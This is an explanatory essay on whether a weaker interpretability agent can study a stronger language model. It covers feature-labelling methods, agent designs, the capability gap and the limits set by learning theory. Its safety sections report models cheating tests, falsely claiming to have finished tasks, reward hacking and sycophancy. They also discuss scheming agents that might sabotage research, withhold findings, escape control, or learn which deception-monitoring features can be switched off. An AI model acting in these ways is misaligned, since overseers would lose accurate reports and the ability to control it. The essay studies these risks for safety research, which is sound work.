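# Can a weaker AI agent interpret a stronger model?

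## What is an interpretability agent, and what makes it weaker than its target?

An interpretability agent is an AI system that studies another AI model. It forms hypotheses about how that model works, tests them with experiments and revises them when the results contradict them. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers choose how a neural network learns, but they do not write the procedures it ends up with, so someone has to work them out after training. Doing this by hand is slow. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), contains 307,200 neurons, and current models are far larger.

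An *investigating agent* chooses experiments on a *target model*, runs them and revises its hypotheses about the target. The agent can be stronger than the target, about equal to it, or weaker. The *capability gap* is how far the target exceeds the agent on a specified measure. Most published experiments use a strong agent to study a weak model. Researchers know much less about the reverse case, which matters if people want the most advanced systems examined by an investigator that is not itself dangerous.

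### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries. Nobody can read such a list directly. Looking at one neuron at a time doesn't help much, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls such neurons polysemantic.

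Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or units inside the model that respond to a recognisable property of the input. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) gives a simple example. If a direction responds strongly to the tokens "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", "city names" is a fitting description. To measure how strongly the feature responds to a token, researchers multiply the activation and the direction entry by entry and add up the products. They call the result the feature's activation on that token, which is a second and slightly confusing use of the word.

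A *sparse autoencoder* is the usual tool for finding features in bulk. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation *h* as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One half turns *h* into a list *z* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the other half rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

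where the left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises using many features or large strengths, and λ sets the balance. The dictionary that Li and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features per layer. On the token "Paris" it might use a city feature, a France feature and a few dozen others. None of them arrives with a label, and most of the work in this section is about supplying one.

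To build a *probe*, a researcher picks a property in advance, such as "this token names a city", and trains a small classifier to predict it from the model's activations. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about that property. The model may not use that information, and Barez and colleagues warn against treating probe accuracy as evidence that it does.

Two kinds of intervention can test whether a model uses the information in its activations. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running. In Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. Li and colleagues run a model on "Paris is the capital of",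 then overwrite one of its activations with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of". If the answer changes from France to Italy, the overwritten activation carried information that the model was using. If the answer stays the same, the result is less clear, since the model may have another way to reach that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar intervention, in which researchers replaced the concept of Texas with that of California partway through a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

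All of these are *white-box tools*, which read or change the model's internals. *Black-box tools* use only the model's inputs and outputs. An investigating agent may have either kind or both.

### Explain, simulate and score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project, set the standard method for automatically labelling neurons in language models. The method uses two models besides the target. An *explainer* receives text on which the neuron or feature was active, together with the activations, and writes a short description. A *simulator* then receives the description and some text, without the true activations, and predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. The description scores highly if these predictions match the true activations. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator and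 GPT-2 XL as the target, so the target was far weaker than the model interpreting it. According to *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the OpenAI team ran the target on 50,000 texts and gave the explainer the 20 that activated the neuron most, because random texts led to worse descriptions.

The score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the simulated ones *s* over the tokens *t* of a text:

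score = Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)(*s*ₜ − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)² · Σ(*s*ₜ − *s̄*)²]

where *ā* and *s̄* are the averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means no linear relation. Here is the city feature on five tokens, with invented numbers and two candidate descriptions.

| Token | True activation | Simulated from "city names" | Simulated from "words about France" |
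|---|---|---|---|
| from | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| to | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| today | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 3, so their differences from the average are −3, 5, −2, 3 and −3. The simulation from "city names" averages 4, with differences of −4, 6, −4, 6 and −4. Multiplying each true difference by its simulated counterpart and adding the products gives 12 + 30 + 8 + 18 + 12 = 80. The squared differences sum to 56 and 120, so the score is 80/√(56 × 120), or about 0.98. Correlation ignores overall scale, so the simulator isn't penalized for guessing too high overall, with 10s where the true activations were 8 and 6. For "words about France", the score is 50/√(56 × 80), or about 0.75.

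So the better description scores higher, but a wrong one still scores 0.75 on this text. A third candidate, "capital cities", would produce the same simulated numbers as "city names" and tie with it at 0.98. More careful scoring can't separate the two unless the text includes a token like "NYC", which is a city but not a capital.

A weak simulator can also lower the score of a correct description. Suppose the simulator does not recognise "Tokyo" as a city. Given the correct description, "city names", it predicts 0 on that token, and the description's score falls to 0.75, the same as the wrong answer's. A low score can therefore result from a bad description or a bad simulator, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

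There is a deeper limit. OpenAI, announcing *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, pointed out that the method describes a correlation with the input and leaves out what the neuron does afterwards. A neuron active on full stops could be preparing a capital letter for the next word, or it could be counting sentences. Both would earn the same label and the same score. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test for this, which Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring. It puts the simulated activations into the running target in place of the real ones and measures how far the output moves, compared with how far it moves when the neuron is stuck at its average value:

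ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with average activations)

A perfect simulation leaves the output unchanged and scores 1, while one that does no better than the average scores 0. The test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation instead, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

### The loop of an investigating agent

The explainer in that method gets one set of texts as evidence and writes one answer. An investigating agent decides what to look at next, which gives it a third role, *experimenter*.

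In the city feature example, the agent first collects the texts that activate the feature most strongly and finds "Tokyo" and "Paris" near the top. It then lists hypotheses that fit, perhaps city names, capital cities and words about travel, and chooses experiments that can distinguish between them. "She lives in NYC" should activate a city feature but not a capital-city feature, and "The airport queue was long" should activate only a travel feature. If the feature responds strongly to "NYC" and not at all to the airport sentence, the agent drops the capital-city and travel hypotheses. It then tests the remaining one by checking whether the feature also responds to "Paris" in "Paris Hilton". If it does, "city names" needs revising, since the feature may be tracking certain words whatever they refer to. After that, the agent may steer or patch to learn whether the feature affects the output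 at all. Finally, it states a conclusion, which may be that the feature has no single meaning.

Several systems from 2026 work roughly like this. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, which tests competing hypotheses about a feature in parallel. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not, then revises the hypothesis where the results are weakest. It stops when the leading hypothesis stabilizes or the budget runs out, and if two different hypotheses do equally well, it reports both. Because it could try other texts, InterpAgent found in one case that a feature was activated by informal French. A single-pass explainer had labelled the feature as being about technology and troubleshooting, which was the subject of the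 texts it had seen.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that studies the parts of a *circuit*, a set of components that together carry out some task. In each round, the agent reads the last results, states three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments, giving a reason for each. It averaged about 14 tool calls over four or five rounds per component. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) proposes HYVE, an agent that has a similar job but writes and runs its own Python code. When an experiment refutes a hypothesis, the refuted claim goes back into HYVE's context before it proposes another. Both agents start from a circuit that humans or other software have already located, so they don't have to do a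 good part of the search themselves.

No agent in these set-ups is weaker than its target in any ordinary sense. Haklay and colleagues' largest target was LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, and HYVE's main targets were tiny networks built for tasks like counting and sorting.

### Where weakness would hurt

Explainer, simulator and experimenter need different abilities, and a weak model could be adequate in one role and useless in another.

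The explainer has to recognise what a set of examples has in common. A weak explainer will tend to give a label that is too broad, or miss a concept that it lacks itself. A *verbalizer* is an explainer that takes the activation itself as input and describes the information it holds. Researchers have to train it for this, so its skill depends on that training as well as on its general ability. The simulator applies a given description to text, token by token. It does not need to discover anything, but as the Tokyo example shows, its lack of knowledge lowers the scores of correct descriptions. The experimenter has to work out which observation would count against its preferred hypothesis, get the experiment to run, and interpret the result honestly. A weak experimenter's failures will probably be hard to notice, because it will stop early with a plausible label.

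Khan and colleagues offer some evidence that the experimenter's job is the hard one. When they ran HYVE with strong language models as the agent, its hypotheses usually fitted the observations. Failures came more often at later steps, from incomplete test plans, code that crashed, or hypotheses that the agent never confirmed or ruled out. But these agents were strong and their targets were very easy. A weaker agent studying a stronger model might well fail earlier, by failing to think of the right hypothesis.

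If a small model chooses the experiments but a frontier model writes or scores the descriptions, the investigator as a whole is not weak.

### Four meanings of "weaker"

The simplest meaning of "weaker" is having fewer parameters. Anyone can count the parameters of an open model, but companies often don't disclose the number for their commercial models. Parameter count also doesn't measure how good the training was, and a recent small model may outperform an older large one.

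Most people take "weaker" to mean less generally capable, with worse scores on broad tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. This meaning is closer to what matters, though an average over many subjects can hide a large gap in the one subject an investigation depends on.

An agent can also have less research skill. *TastyBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one part of this, research taste, as picking the right experiments to get more insight from the same computing power. Researchers at Anthropic tried to measure something similar with TASTE, a benchmark that tests how often a model prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers across 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The measure is rough, since human researchers agree with its labels only an estimated 77% of the time, and with 92 pairs, chance can easily move a score by five percentage points. It also covers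 only the judging of proposals, while an interpretability agent has to carry out the experiment as well.

Finally, "weaker" can mean less able at dangerous tasks. Barez and colleagues list keeping a model from acquiring certain capabilities, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, as a safety aim in its own right. Developers could filter such material out of an agent's training data and leave its coding and experimental skill intact. The agent would then be weaker than its target at dangerous tasks and perhaps equal to it at everything else. But the target may contain features about the filtered subject, such as the one related to developing biological weapons that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. An agent trained without that material may be unable to name them.

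These measures can conflict. Li and colleagues trained several models, including copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, to describe what is inside Llama-3.1-8B. With the same lightweight training method for both, the 8-billion-parameter explainer got a simulator score of 50.6 out of 100 on whole activations, while the best 70-billion-parameter version got 33.8. On features from a sparse autoencoder they were about level, at 45.6 and 45.2. The larger model was stronger in general ability, but it did worse on whole activations because its own activations are organised differently from the target's. The smaller explainer had *privileged access*, the advantage a model has in explaining its own internals over another model trained for the same task. An investigator that differs from its target lacks that advantage, and the 8-billion-parameter explainer was the same size as its target. The comparison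 does show that we can't infer a model's skill at explaining from its parameter count.

When Khan and colleagues ran HYVE on two models, the programming specialist was better at writing code that ran, but worse at describing components. The specialist was Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model, and the other was OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4. Qwen's code ran without error 62% of the time, against 52% for GPT-5.4, although simpler code also crashes less. Its component descriptions scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.46 for GPT-5.4.

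## Why keep the investigating agent weaker than its target?

A developer with a newly trained model needs to know whether it would do something catastrophic if it had the chance, but can't safely find out by giving it the chance. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Examining the model's internals is one way to approach it. But if an equally advanced AI does the examining, the developer needs a reason to trust that AI as well. A weaker agent might avoid this difficulty if the developer can establish through ordinary testing that it is trustworthy, then use it to help determine whether the stronger model is too.

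This plan assumes that a less capable agent is easier to trust, can do less harm if it turns out to be misaligned, is cheap enough to run in large numbers, and is available before anyone has cleared its successor. I think availability is a much stronger argument than the others.

### Testing the premises

The main worry about trust is *scheming*, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says that to scheme for power, a model has to understand its own situation, plan and act on its plans, and care about long-term consequences. He questions whether research in fields like interpretability requires a model to understand much about its situation. An agent that runs patching experiments has to know a lot about neural networks,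 but perhaps very little about who is running it and why.

He also reports an opposing view, "If science then scheming", which holds that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. If that is right, a non-scheming agent can only help with interpretability work that doesn't require science at that level. Labelling features may well be such work, but finding an aim that a model is trying to hide may require top-level science.

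An agent can also be untrustworthy without scheming. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train bad behaviour out of small open models, mostly of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents in this study were stronger than their targets, but even the small target models had problems such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). An investigating agent with the same problems could tell researchers what they expect to hear about a feature without any plan to mislead them.

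A weaker agent may be more prone to such habits because it finds the same investigation harder. Bowkis and colleagues observe that models cheat and oversell more on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples.

Weakness does more to limit harm, but it limits some harms more than others. Carlsmith lists several things a scheming research agent might do, including copying itself out of the developer's control, manipulating people, sabotaging the research and deliberately withholding good work. Escape and manipulation take skill, so a weaker agent is less likely to manage them, but it needs very little skill to leave a finding out of a report.

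An interpretability agent may also learn sensitive information, such as which features the developer monitors for signs of deception and which interventions switch those features off. Carlsmith considers a related objection, that alignment research makes AIs engage with dangerous subjects like computer security and human psychology. He thinks the extra risk is worth taking, partly because frontier models have already learned about those subjects in training. That reason doesn't apply to facts about an unreleased model's internals, which the agent learns during its investigation. Anthropic has studied confining dual-use knowledge to modules that developers can switch off, but this wouldn't obviously help with knowledge the agent gains while investigating. The developer would have to control where the agent's notes go and which people and AI systems can read them.

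Careless agents could leak information to the target too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that names an evaluation file "scheming_test.py", which tips off the target that it is being tested. A target stronger than the agent will probably be better at noticing clues like this.

Published cost figures mostly compare AI with people, which leaves open whether a weak AI costs less than a strong one per correct conclusion. Chen and colleagues, for example, put their agents at roughly $4 an hour in model fees, against the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Running many copies of a weak AI increases coverage, since a thousand copies can study a thousand features at once, but it doesn't produce a thousand independent findings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one investigation has a 50% chance of missing a hidden aim. Ten independent investigations would all miss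 it about once in a thousand cases. If the ten agents are copies with the same blind spot, the chance that they all miss it stays close to 50%. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this error in combining evidence. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe can look like overwhelming evidence even when they all depend on one mistaken assumption.

The remaining reason is availability, because the stronger model has not yet been cleared for use. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1. If the resulting safety assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The hope is that each capability gap is small enough for the older agent to manage the extra work. Something like the first half of this already happens, since frontier models now help build their successors, according to Anthropic's *Automated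 Alignment Researchers* (2026). I think this is the best argument for a weaker agent, because using an uncleared model to clear itself would assume that it can already be trusted. But the argument only supports using the strongest cleared agent, which may be just one generation behind the target. The chain also has to start from an agent that deserves trust, and if the developer wrongly clears one generation, that generation helps judge the next.

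### What a stronger agent gains

The best measurement of what the developer gives up comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words. A separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements them and reports back, so differences in coding skill have little effect on the scores. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor used for AI, and at most 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

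Their main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

for reaching the same score. Two attempts rarely end level, so the comparison uses the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finishes at a score after 40 hours and the model passed that score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the tasks, so its result covers the other seven. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, and o1, an older OpenAI model, had one of 0.07. Among frontier models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

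If the recent trend carried over to interpretability, an agent released six months before its target would need about four times as much experimental computing as an agent of the target's own generation, and one released a year before would need sixteen times as much. But the benchmark also measures the quality of the final result after the whole budget is spent, and this has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. At that rate, the agent released six months earlier would still get about three quarters of the newer one's improvement over a naive solution. So with a modest gap, the developer mainly needs more computing time, and Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less of it than capabilities experiments do. More computing might not make up for a large gap, though, because models like o1 often couldn't get much beyond their first solution and mostly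 just adjusted its settings.

Extra thinking can make up some of a weaker agent's disadvantage. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Its estimated efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, although the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. In this set-up, Opus 5.0 was statistically indistinguishable from the stronger Opus 5.5 but cost 42% more to run.

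It's uncertain how far any of this applies to interpretability. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to stop models training on them, but the areas they name include selecting training data, training and fine-tuning models, modelling human preferences and defending models against adversarial prompts. They don't name interpretability as one. Every task also has a clear numerical score, which an agent looking for an unknown problem inside a model usually lacks.

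One of their side experiments comes closer. On four tasks they hid the scoring method and left the models to work out whether they were making progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell to 49% of its normal value and the older Opus 4.5's fell to 40%, though with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Both models built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden test was, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. An interpretability agent that tests its hypothesis this badly may report success even when the hypothesis is wrong.

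Stronger agents have a similar problem. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

### Is interpretability easy to check?

Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about false reassurance, and their argument doesn't depend on capability gaps or scheming. They distinguish two ways automated alignment research can fail. The researchers may find no solution and know it, or they may produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. The second failure is most likely on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train agents on human approval,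 the errors that remain are the ones human reviewers tend to miss. Scientists in most fields eventually correct such errors, but a developer might deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

Choosing an agent too weak to scheme does nothing about this. A weaker agent might help with one item on their list, arguments that humans can't follow, because it is less likely to come up with them.

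So it matters how easily interpretability work can be checked, and the sources differ on this. Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues, say their own project was comparatively safe to automate because they tested fixes against a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. They contrast this with hard-to-supervise problems such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge, meaning what it knows but may not say, which is close to what many people want from interpretability. Carlsmith is more optimistic. He classes work on internal circuits with ordinary empirical science, because researchers can test their explanations by intervening on the features. But Bowkis and colleagues count white-box evidence as a proxy for alignment, so someone still has to judge what it implies.

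I think these positions are mostly compatible, because interpretability produces very different kinds of claims. If an agent reports that replacing a certain activation changes the model's answer from France to Italy, anyone with access to the model can rerun the experiment. They can also test a report of a hidden aim if it comes with an intervention that switches the resulting behaviour on and off. People may still argue about what to call the aim, but they can see the effect without trusting the agent.

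A report that the model has no hidden aim is much harder to check than a report that it has one. A thorough agent and an incompetent one could both write it, and no single experiment can show which one did. A weaker agent is therefore more useful for finding hidden aims than for ruling them out. Unfortunately, the decision to release a model depends heavily on reports that rule them out.

### The alternatives

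An agent as strong as the target would probably choose better experiments and miss less. If the developer already had good grounds to trust it, there would be little reason to prefer a weaker one. But if the developer lacks those grounds, the agent's skill also makes sabotage harder to catch. Carlsmith considers getting useful research out of AIs that may be scheming, by checking their output rigorously and closing off opportunities for harm. He calls the idea scary and wants any such use to be temporary, but he is more hopeful about it for empirical work than for conceptual work. On that view, a suspect strong agent could reasonably propose patching experiments for others to rerun, but it shouldn't be the one to declare the target safe.

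Asking the target to explain itself would make use of its privileged access, but the investigation would then rely mainly on the model it is investigating. Any motive the target has for hiding something also applies to its explanations, so someone else has to test them.

Humans with tools avoid that conflict of interest and still seem to be better at some of the work. TasteVal gives the Researcher its problem, whereas an investigator of a new model has to decide what to look for. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This evidence is imperfect because an unpublished idea may still be good.

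Human researchers are slow, scarce and expensive. An expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including salary, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. Humans could not study a large model feature by feature at that price, so in practice they would direct agents and check a sample of the results. If the target is more capable than any human researcher, humans are weaker investigators too, and the capability gap may limit them in the same ways it limits a weak agent.

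## Must an interpreter be as capable as the thing it interprets?

According to an old saying, if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. If the same is true of AI, a weaker agent has no hope of interpreting a stronger model, because whatever makes the model worth worrying about also makes it too complex for the agent to understand. The saying came up in *New OpenAI Paper*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's attempt to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, where commenters gave a serious argument for each side.

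### The argument from sophistication

The saying mixes two claims. One is about storage. An interpreter that has to hold a complete copy of the target, plus some thoughts about it, needs more room than the target takes up. This is true, but it is a weak objection to using a weaker interpreter, since understanding something rarely requires holding all of it at once, and an agent can keep the target's weights on a disk and its own notes in files. One commenter also pointed to quines, short programs that print their own source code in full, but wondered whether reproducing yourself counts as understanding yourself.

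The other claim, about sophistication, is much stronger. A smarter mind probably uses better algorithms, and understanding a better algorithm takes more intelligence. The commenter who defended this view compared it to arguing with someone less used to debate, who may hear "A implies B" and take it to mean "A and B", or only "A". Studying A and B more closely doesn't help, because the person is missing the rule that connects them. Similarly, a weak agent might label every feature of a strong model correctly and still not understand what the model is doing. On this view, no fixed level of ability is enough, because an interpreter needs more ability as its target becomes more capable.

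The reply in the thread was that an interpreter needs some minimum ability, but that there is no obvious reason for this minimum to rise with the target's size. A larger model has more neurons and circuits, so there is more work to do, but each one may be no harder to interpret than before.

The same commenter answered the debating example by saying that someone who can't follow "if A then B" may still understand "not" and "or". An exhausting but effective method is to teach them "not A" until it feels like a plain statement, call that statement C, and then teach them "C or B", which is logically equivalent to "if A then B".

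A toy network shows how this might carry over to AI. Suppose that every neuron combines two neurons from the layer below using a simple operation. A neuron in layer 6 can then depend on up to 2⁶ = 64 input values, and one in layer 32 on up to 2³², which is over four billion. Nobody could understand a description of a neuron in terms of that many inputs. But an interpreter that already understands layer 31 can describe a neuron in layer 32 by naming two neurons and the operation that combines them, so the description is no longer than it was for a neuron in layer 6.

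A weak interpreter has an easier task in the toy network than in a real one. Real neurons combine far more than two others, and mistakes accumulate from layer to layer. If an interpreter gets each layer's step right 99% of the time, independently, it gets a whole chain of 32 steps right only about 72% of the time. One commenter in the thread sketched a programme in which people analyse a few parts of a network by hand, write down the procedure and have an AI apply it to the rest. The commenter warned that every part might need its own kind of analysis, leaving no common procedure for the AI to apply, or that the finished labels might not be particularly useful. Even if the programme worked, the commenter expected that a smart human would have to direct it.

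So the two sides disagree about whether a strong model's computation splits into pieces that a weaker agent can understand one at a time. We have to measure whether the pieces get harder to understand as real models get larger, but we can prove that some large systems split up this way.

### A short procedure for a machine of any size

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L\*, a procedure for identifying an unknown automaton by asking two kinds of questions. The learner starts out knowing only the alphabet. It can ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string (a *membership query*), or propose a complete automaton and ask whether it is correct (an *equivalence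 query*). A teacher answers an equivalence query with "yes" or with a counterexample, a string that one of the two automata accepts and the other rejects.

L\* keeps two lists of strings, *access words* and *test words*. Each access word leads to a different state of the machine, and the test words show that the states differ. If the machine accepts one access word followed by a test word but rejects another access word followed by the same test word, the two access words must lead to different states. L\* tries every letter from each known state and adds a new state whenever the result behaves differently from all the known ones. Once every letter from every known state leads to a known state, L\* draws the machine and asks the teacher whether it is correct.

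For example, a machine that accepts strings of *a*'s and *b*'s containing an even number of *a*'s has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", but the learner isn't given this information. Both lists start with just the empty string, ε.

| String | Accepted? | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | There is a first state, and it accepts |
| *a* | no | Reading *a* leads somewhere new, a second state that rejects |
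| *b* | yes | Reading *b* in the first state stays there |
| *aa* | yes | Reading *a* in the second state returns to the first |
| *ab* | no | Reading *b* in the second state stays there |

After five membership queries, the learner has an answer for every letter in both states. It proposes the two-state machine, and the teacher confirms that it is correct.

The first proposal is often wrong. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, works through a machine that accepts a string when its number of *b*'s leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. This machine rejects ε, *a* and *b*, so the learner proposes a one-state machine that rejects everything, which fits all the evidence so far. The teacher answers with the counterexample *bbb*. The learner searches it for a point where the proposed machine goes wrong, and this gives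 it one new state and one new test word. Its second proposal also rejects everything, and the teacher can return *bbb* again. The third proposal has four states and is correct.

For a machine whose smallest version has *m* states, with *k* letters in the alphabet and counterexamples of at most *n* letters, L\* needs no more than

*m* equivalence queries and *m*²(1 + *k*) + *m* log₂ *n* membership queries.

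For two states and two letters, the *m*²(1 + *k*) part comes to 12. For a thousand states, it comes to 3 million, and the other part adds about 10,000 if the counterexamples are a thousand letters long. The learner also needs up to a thousand equivalence queries. Doubling the number of states therefore roughly quadruples the work. That is far less work than proposing one candidate after another, which would never finish because there are 1000²⁰⁰⁰ ways to connect a thousand states with two letters.

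The procedure is the same for two states as for a thousand. It fits on a page, and no step takes more insight than comparing two rows of answers. The learner's notes do grow with the target. Three million yes-or-no answers fill about 375 kilobytes, while a table that fully describes the target would fit in about 3. The interpreter therefore needs more storage than its target, consistent with the storage claim, but only to record answers. Inventing L\* took insight, but Angluin has already done that, and an agent can apply the procedure without being able to invent it.

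### What L\* assumes

L\* disproves the saying as a general law, but neural networks meet few of its conditions.

The biggest problem is the teacher. Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a real network, because nobody has a correct description of the network to compare the hypothesis with. An agent could test its hypothesis on random inputs instead, but random tests miss rare exceptions. If a hypothesis is wrong on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests will miss the error about 99% of the time, and a dangerous behaviour that depends on an unusual trigger could easily be that rare. Membership queries alone can't show that a hypothesis is right, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of answers.

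Size is another difficulty. At 16 bits per entry, a single activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. There may be that many states, and the number of queries L\* needs grows with the square of the number of states. It also grows with the size of the alphabet. For a thousand-state machine, the bound rises from 3 million queries with two letters to 100 billion with 100,000 tokens. L\* could only be practical for some narrow behaviour that can be described with a few states and a few kinds of input.

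L\* returns the smallest automaton that behaves like the target, but the target may work very differently inside. The automaton's states also have no meanings attached. Someone given a diagram of a thousand numbered states could predict the machine's behavior perfectly and still might not say they understood it.

An investigating agent has one advantage over L\*, which uses only black-box queries. The agent can also inspect and change the target's internals.

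### Problems that are hard for everyone

The same automata become very hard to learn if the learner can't ask questions and must instead predict the labels of new examples after seeing random labelled ones. Kearns and Valiant (1994) proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that an efficient method for doing this could be used to break RSA, a widely used encryption system. The same is true for Boolean formulae and for constant-depth threshold circuits, which are a simplified kind of neural network. These results apply even if the learner does only slightly better than guessing, and whatever form its hypothesis takes.

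The proof relies on public-key encryption. Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps secret the information that makes decryption easy. Eve, an eavesdropper, can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each encrypted message, paired with its original, is an example of what the decryption function does. That function is small, since anyone with Alice's secret can write it as a short program. So if Eve could efficiently learn every small function from examples, she could read Alice's messages. If the encryption is secure, there must be some small functions that she can't learn efficiently this way.

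Kearns and Valiant's only assumption about Eve is that her computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A far more intelligent Eve under the same limit would also fail, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a strong interpreter over a weak one.

It also suggests that access can matter more than intelligence. A simple procedure can learn finite automata efficiently if it can experiment and get corrected, while even a brilliant learner that can only watch cannot, provided the encryption is secure. Experiments don't always help this much. Angluin and Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, under similar cryptographic assumptions, choosing your own inputs doesn't make Boolean formulae, constant-depth threshold circuits, or intersections of several finite automata efficiently learnable.

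Unlike Eve, an interpreter with white-box tools has the target's weights, so if the target computes a decryption function, Alice's secret is somewhere in them. The difficulty is finding the part that matters. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this difficulty in multi-layer perceptrons, plain networks that also form a large part of today's language models. In one of its problems, an algorithm is given a network, an input and a number *u*, and must either find a set of at most *u* neurons that produces the same output as the whole network on its own, or report that none exists.

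Checking a proposed set is quick because it takes only one run, but finding one is hard. The neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 2 × 10⁴⁸ different sets of ten. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a method guaranteed to solve it efficiently would also solve a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The problem stays hard when the network is shallow. It also stays hard when the method only has to find a set close to the smallest possible size or be right most of the time, under all five definitions of these looser goals that they tried. Finding a small set of neurons whose activations can be replaced to change the output as desired is also NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is harder still, because even checking an answer may mean going through all the inputs.

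Greater capability helps little here. If each neuron added to the network doubles the search time, an agent with a thousand times the computing power could handle only about ten more neurons. The result covers every algorithm, including any that a far more intelligent agent might invent.

These are worst-case results, though, and training might produce networks with structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far count against it. A stronger agent could also find better shortcuts for ordinary cases. The theorems therefore don't imply that weak and strong interpreters are equally good, only that neither should expect a guarantee of finding the smallest circuit in an arbitrary network.

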